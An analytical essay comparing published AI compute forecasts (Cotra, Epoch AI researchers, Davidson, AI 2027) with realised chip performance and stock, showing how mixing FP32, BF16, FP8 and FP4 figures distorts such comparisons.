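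Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by accounting for speed and rounding error separately. They divide each operation's FLOP count by its format's speed-up, which gives a compute budget in BF16-equivalent FLOP, and they count the harm from rounding only in the loss. A forecaster can do the same by starting from 16-bit capacity and applying the net gain once.

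## Restating earlier forecasts at matched precision

In April 2025, AI 2027 projected that Nvidia's Rubin chip would reach 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is one and a half times the dense BF16 peak of 4 × 10^15 that Nvidia now lists. It is also about a third of the listed dense FP8 peak (17.5 × 10^15) and a sixth of the FP4 peak (35 × 10^15), but only the BF16 comparison is fair because it matches the precision of the forecast. Other well-known forecasts used FP32, FP8 or a unit that does not fix the number of bits, so each needs its own comparison.

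### The number formats behind five forecasts

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled how far transistors can shrink and concluded that GPUs would stop getting faster sometime between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32. Rubin's FP32 peak is 1.3 × 10^14, near the bottom of that range. Its BF16 peak is four times the top of the range and its FP4 peak 35 times, so comparing either with the forecast could wrongly suggest that Nvidia had already passed the predicted limit. The TF32 peak, 2 × 10^15, is also the wrong figure to use because TF32, despite its name, keeps only ten fraction bits, as many as FP16.

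The same two researchers also found, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), that FP32 speed per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) assumed a similar rate of improvement but seems to have used 16-bit figures. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. The brain estimates have no number format, so the format matters only for the price of computation. In a 2022 update, Cotra wrote that the report had used Nvidia's V100 as its reference chip and that the A100 offered two to three times as much compute per dollar. The A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100 in FP16 but only 1.2 times as fast in FP32, so 16-bit figures fit that comparison much better.

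A doubling every 2.5 years means a 5.3-fold gain in speed per dollar from 2020 to 2026. Comparing the A100 with Rubin gives a rough check. Epoch AI puts the A100's price at $12,000, and $80,000 is a plausible guess for Rubin's. At these prices, a dollar buys 1.9 times as much BF16 speed as in 2020, but no more FP32 speed. Comparing Rubin's FP8 peak with the A100's BF16 peak would give an 8.4-fold gain and make the forecast look too cautious. If Rubin cost only $50,000, the gains would be 1.6-fold in FP32 and 3.1-fold in BF16, still short of 5.3. Two chips are a small sample, particularly for checking the FP32 trend, which included many gaming cards.

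Jaime Sevilla and colleagues built a change of format into their forecast. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), they concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. To estimate how much power it would need, they started from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B and assumed three improvements:

4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (FP8 instead of 16-bit) × 3 (a longer run) = 24

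With these improvements, the run needs about 6 gigawatts. Counting the 2 × 10^29 FLOP as 16-bit operations would remove the factor of 2 and raise the requirement to 12 gigawatts.

Sevilla and colleagues therefore expected chips and number format together to give an eightfold gain in performance per kilowatt by 2030. AI 2027 puts the H100 at about 1 petaFLOP/s of FP16 per kilowatt of data-centre power. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre provides 1.6 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt in BF16 and 7.0 in FP8. On paper, Rubin has already achieved about a sevenfold gain, but the split between chips and format is very different from what Sevilla and colleagues expected. The gain at matched precision is only 1.6-fold, and moving from BF16 to FP8 supplies the other factor of 4.4.

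Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures training in effective compute, which combines physical FLOP with the quality of algorithms. Its central estimate is that training an artificial general intelligence would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. This unit specifies the year of the algorithms but not the numerical precision of the FLOP. A user could therefore count the gain from FP8 as either faster hardware or better software, and would overstate progress by counting it as both.

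In AI 2027's forecast, Romeo Dean assumes FP16 for FLOP figures but defines an H100-equivalent by total processing performance (TPP), which uses each chip's highest-scoring format. The two conventions agreed for Nvidia's main chips when Dean wrote, including the GB200, but they differ for the GB300 and Rubin.

The table compares each forecast with the outcome, measured in the same number format the forecast used. The last two columns show the result of using the FP8 or FP4 figure instead. Stock figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e), and those for 2026 are extrapolations.

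| Forecast | Quantity | Format assumed | Forecast value | Realised in that format | Read in FP8 | Read in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Gain in compute per dollar, 2020–2026 | 16-bit (inferred) | 5.3× | about 1.9× | 8.4× | 17× |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | Highest speed GPUs will reach, FLOP/s | FP32 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^14 so far | 1.75 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^16 |
| Davidson | Training compute for AGI, 2022 algorithms | not fixed by the unit | 10^36 FLOP | no outcome yet | – | – |
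| Sevilla and colleagues | Gain in peak speed per watt by 2030, from 16-bit H100 | FP8 | 8× | 7× so far | 7× | 14× |
| AI 2027 | Rubin's peak, FLOP/s | FP16 | 6 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 35 × 10^15 |
| AI 2027 | World stock, end of 2025 | TPP | 18 million | about 23 million | about 21 million | about 33 million |
| AI 2027 | World stock, end of 2026 | TPP | 40 million | about 51 million by September | about 44 million | about 80 million |

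For forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, mistaking one precision for another matters less than the table might suggest. AI 2027 projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, mistaking 8-bit for 16-bit operations, a twofold error, shifts a forecast date by about seven months, and a fourfold error shifts it by a little over a year. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of the compute required are uncertain by many factors of ten, which corresponds to years or decades.

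### A trend that runs from FP32 to 16-bit chips

A forecaster who extends a historical trend can include gains from lower precision without noticing. The early chips in the data may have only FP32 figures, while later ones also have figures for shorter formats. If the forecaster uses each chip's best figure, or the one most relevant to AI, the trend switches formats partway through.

Nvidia's K20X and H100 show how much difference matching precision makes. The K20X of 2012 peaked at 3.94 teraFLOP/s in FP32. Ten years later, the H100 reached 67 in FP32, 989 in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. The table fits a constant growth rate between the two chips in three ways and extends each fit by four years, to Rubin.

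| H100 figure used | Growth, 2012–2022 | Doubling time | Extrapolated to 2026 | Rubin's peak in that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 17× | 2.4 years | 0.21 × 10^15 | 0.13 × 10^15 |
| BF16 | 251× | 1.3 years | 9.0 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| FP8 | 502× | 1.1 years | 24 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 |

Only the first row measures progress in a single format. In the second row, the switch from FP32 to BF16 multiplies the H100's figure by nearly 15. Only part of that increase comes from shorter numbers, because the BF16 figure also comes from tensor cores and the FP32 figure does not. The moves to shorter numbers and to tensor cores were single steps, but they appear as steady growth in the fitted line, and extending that line means assuming that designers will keep finding more such steps at the same rate.

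In the BF16 row, the extrapolated figure for 2026 is more than twice Rubin's actual BF16 peak. Defending the trend with Rubin's FP8 figure of 17.5 × 10^15 relies on another change of format. Moving to FP4 would provide one more such change, after which there is little room to reduce the number of bits further. A forecaster who adds an allowance for low-precision training on top of such a trend also counts part of the gain twice.

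AI 2027's chip forecast largely avoids this problem because it compares every Nvidia chip in FP16. Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100, with 2.4 times the chip area. Speed per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year, which matches the historical trend he took from Epoch AI.

Repeating the calculation with Rubin's real peaks, and keeping Dean's figure for the area, gives three different rates:

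- BF16 throughout: 1.19-fold a year
- FP8 throughout: 1.54-fold a year
- BF16 for the H100 and FP8 for Rubin: 1.95-fold a year

The first two are valid measures of different things. The third mixes formats, so extending it for another three years would predict a 7.4-fold gain, compared with 1.7-fold at the BF16 rate of progress.

### AI 2027's Rubin forecast

Dean built the figure of 6 × 10^15 from three expected gains over the previous generation: more silicon, a denser manufacturing process and a small allowance for everything else. Together, he expected these to give about 2.4 times the B200's 16-bit speed. The real gain over GB200 is 1.6-fold in BF16 and 3.5-fold in FP8 and FP4, so no single multiplier could have been right for all three formats.

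The forecast gives no figure for Rubin in FP8. The usual rule that speed doubles when the number of bits halves would have implied 12 × 10^15, and Nvidia's figure is 46% higher. The forecast is therefore 50% too high in the format Dean used, and about a third too low when the rule is used to extend it to FP8.

This affects the stock forecast because H100-equivalents depend on TPP. The chip Dean expected, with 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, would have a TPP of 96,000 and count as 6.1 H100e. The actual Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 and counts as 8.9 H100e because of its FP8 and FP4 speed. In AI 2027's own unit, each Rubin therefore adds 46% more to the stock than Dean expected, even though it is a third slower at 16-bit arithmetic.

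Nvidia had announced details of Rubin just before AI 2027 came out, and Dean notes that he had not yet incorporated them. Using them might have made the 16-bit forecast worse, because analysts at the time mistook Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for a dense figure. Halving that twice to convert from 4 to 16 bits gives 12.5 petaFLOP/s, about three times Rubin's actual 16-bit peak.

The forecast of energy use was more accurate at matched precision. Dean expected about 3,300 watts of data-centre power per Rubin GPU, or 1.81 petaFLOP/s of FP16 per kilowatt. Nvidia's data-centre design has 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts, or 2,500 watts each. It provides 1.6 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt in BF16, 12% less than Dean forecast. In FP8 it provides 7.0, almost twice the 3.6 obtained by doubling Dean's FP16 figure.

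Unlike compute forecasts, memory bandwidth forecasts can be compared without choosing a number format, because bandwidth is measured in bytes per second. AI 2027 used bandwidth instead of TPP to estimate how many AI agents a company could run, and forecast 19.2 terabytes per second for a chip it called the R200 Ultra. Nvidia lists the same figure for Rubin. Format matters only when a forecaster converts bytes into a number of weights, since each byte can hold one 8-bit weight or two 4-bit weights.

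### AI 2027's 18, 40 and 100 million H100-equivalents

The stock forecast started at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and rose to 18 million at the end of that year, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The starting point agrees well with later data from Epoch AI's table of chip sales, where shipments through March 2025 total about 9.6 million. Nearly all chips in that stock had a TPP consistent with their 8-bit speed, so the comparison barely depends on the format.

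By the end of 2025, the total had reached 21 million H100 equivalents, 17% above the forecast of 18 million. This adds 4.5 million for the final quarter, the sum of the company sales figures in Voronoi's chart *Ranked*, to the 16.5 million shipped by the end of September. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million on 8 January 2026, but that count left out most of the final quarter, so it isn't evidence of a shortfall against the forecast.

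That total uses 8-bit speeds. Using TPP instead raises it a little, almost entirely because of GB300-class chips. These chips made up about 63% of the computing capacity Nvidia sold in October 2025. If that share held for the rest of the quarter, TPP adds about 1.9 million H100e, which brings the stock in AI 2027's own unit to about 23 million, 27% above the forecast. Counting every Blackwell chip at its FP4 speed gives about 33 million, and the forecast would then look like little more than half the actual stock.

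AI 2027 also leaves out any chip with a TPP below 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's. This excludes Google's TPU v5e, Amazon's first Trainium and Nvidia's H20, among others. These chips account for about 0.9 million H100e in Epoch AI's table, so removing them would lower the total by around 4%. The stock would still be ahead of the forecast by every method.

By the end of September 2026, the stock had probably passed the 40 million H100e forecast for the end of the year. The extrapolated totals are about 43 million H100e at 16 bits, 44 million at 8 bits and 51 million by TPP. The TPP figure assumes that four-fifths of the Blackwell capacity added in the preceding year came from GB300s. The real growth rate could easily be low enough to put the 16-bit and 8-bit totals just below 40 million, but the forecast was for three months later.

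At 8 bits, the year-end total may be about 55 million. This is 21 million multiplied by 2.6, Li's figure for growth in 8-bit compute in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The total is well above 40 million, even without FP4.

Whether the stock reaches 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 will depend much more on the format, because Rubin will make up a large part of the new supply. Growing from 55 million would take another 45 million H100e, equal to 5.1 million Rubin chips by FP8 or 11.1 million by BF16. Rubin counts the same by TPP as by FP8, so the forecast could come true in its own unit while the world's 16-bit capacity stayed far below the 10^23 FLOP/s that 100 million H100s would provide.

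Dean's projection of electricity use shows the same gap. He expected AI data centres to need 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027. At 2,500 watts per GPU, that would power Rubin chips equal to about 100 million H100e in BF16 and 219 million in FP8.

Some forecasters now count in gigawatts, which do not depend on a number format. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects around 370 gigawatts by 2031. Converting that power into computation still requires choosing a format. At Rubin's efficiency, 370 gigawatts would be 600 million H100e in BF16 and 1.3 billion in FP8. Gigawatts also overstate the share of compute that comes from less efficient hardware. China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute by power but only about 5% in H100e.

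### How the authors graded the forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that compute growth was "mostly on pace", while progress across all the quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted rate. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, so the graders averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Weighting every prediction equally would have raised the mean to 75%.

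Switching formats between the starting and final figures would have distorted a grade like this. The graders score progress as a multiple of the predicted pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means on schedule. The forecast called for growth by a factor of 1.8 from March to December 2025. In H100e at 8 bits, the stock grew from 9.6 to 21 million, a factor of 2.2, so the pace was about 1.3. If a grader had converted the starting stock into 16-bit FLOP/s and the final stock into 8-bit FLOP/s, the growth would have been 4.4-fold and the pace 2.5. Keeping to H100e, as the forecast does, prevents that mistake for the chips sold in 2025.

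The largest training run was the possible exception to "on pace". The AI Futures Project guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had yet carried out a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The number format adds to that uncertainty, because an outsider who estimates a run's size from the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time would get twice the answer by assuming FP8 instead of BF16. AI 2027 has training runs growing from 10^27 FLOP to 4 × 10^27 by February 2026, so this doubling equals half of the predicted growth on a logarithmic scale.

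### One training run in two formats

For the largest run in its scenario, AI 2027 gives the total in both formats: 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 4 × 10^28 at FP8. The first figure follows from the forecast's other assumptions. The company trains its model, Agent-2, from April 2026 to March 2027. During that time the world has an average of 38 million H100e, of which the company uses 14%, and it spends 36% of its share on training:

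38 million × 0.14 × 0.36 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

1.9 million × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 30% utilisation ≈ 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP

The FP8 figure doubles the chip's peak and leaves everything else the same. If a developer reports a run of 4 × 10^28 FP8 operations, the run will match this forecast rather than double it.

Doubling overstates the gain, however, because it assumes the same utilisation in both formats. In tests on H100s, FP8 made training 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, so the same chips would perform about 2.6 to 3.2 × 10^28 operations in the same time. After allowing for the small loss of accuracy, these would be equivalent to 2.2 to 3.0 × 10^28 operations at 16 bits. The difference between the two formats is therefore much smaller than the two published totals imply.

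A mismatch in precision would affect other parts of the forecast. Dean divided the run's compute by GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to get a ratio of 1,000, then scaled up the model's size by the square root of that ratio. Using the FP8 total for the new run but not for GPT-4 would double the ratio and make the predicted model 41% larger. The forecast also switches between formats in its estimates for 2024. It gives 10^26 FP16 FLOP for 10,000 H100s used for research experiments over a year, and 2 × 10^25 FP8 FLOP for 1,000 H100s running AI assistants. The first group has ten times as many chips, but its total is only five times as large.

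### The undercount from 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent

The errors so far mostly make progress look faster than it was. The common shortcut of multiplying a stock in H100e by 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the H100's 16-bit peak, can make it look slower. For the 44 million H100e in autumn 2026, this gives 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, but the same chips have a combined 8-bit peak of 8.7 × 10^22. If their owners train in FP8, as Epoch AI believes the major laboratories widely do, the shortcut counts only half the operations the chips can perform.

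A 16-bit total leaves out much less of the useful work. For a model of the same quality, FP8 has a net gain over BF16 of a factor of about 1.1 to 1.5, so the total misses between a tenth and a third of what the stock could do in FP8 training. AI 2027 budgets 4 million H100e and 4 × 10^28 FP16 FLOP for the leading company in 2026. If all of that work were FP8 training, it would amount to 4.4 to 6 × 10^28 16-bit-equivalent operations. But the forecast gives training only 40% of the company's compute, which reduces the undercount to 0.2 to 0.8 × 10^28.

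The shortcut also gives the wrong 16-bit figure when the stock includes chips that speed up more than the H100 does at lower precision. The table shows the result for one chip, in 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Chip and method | H100e × 10^15 | Real BF16 peak | Real FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, any method | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| GB300, by 8-bit speed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| GB300, by TPP | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Rubin, by 8-bit speed or TPP | 8.8 | 4 | 17.5 |

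For Rubin, the result is more than twice the BF16 peak but half the FP8 peak, so it is wrong for both. A forecaster who treats it as a cautious 16-bit estimate would overstate the chip's BF16 performance.

AI 2027 counts the stock by TPP and then converts it at the H100's FP16 speed. These two steps were consistent in April 2025. By autumn 2026, they would convert 51 million H100e into 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is about a fifth more than the stock's real 16-bit peak of 4.2 × 10^22 and about 40% less than its FP8 peak. The remedy is to multiply the number of chips of each type by their peak speed in the format their owners use.
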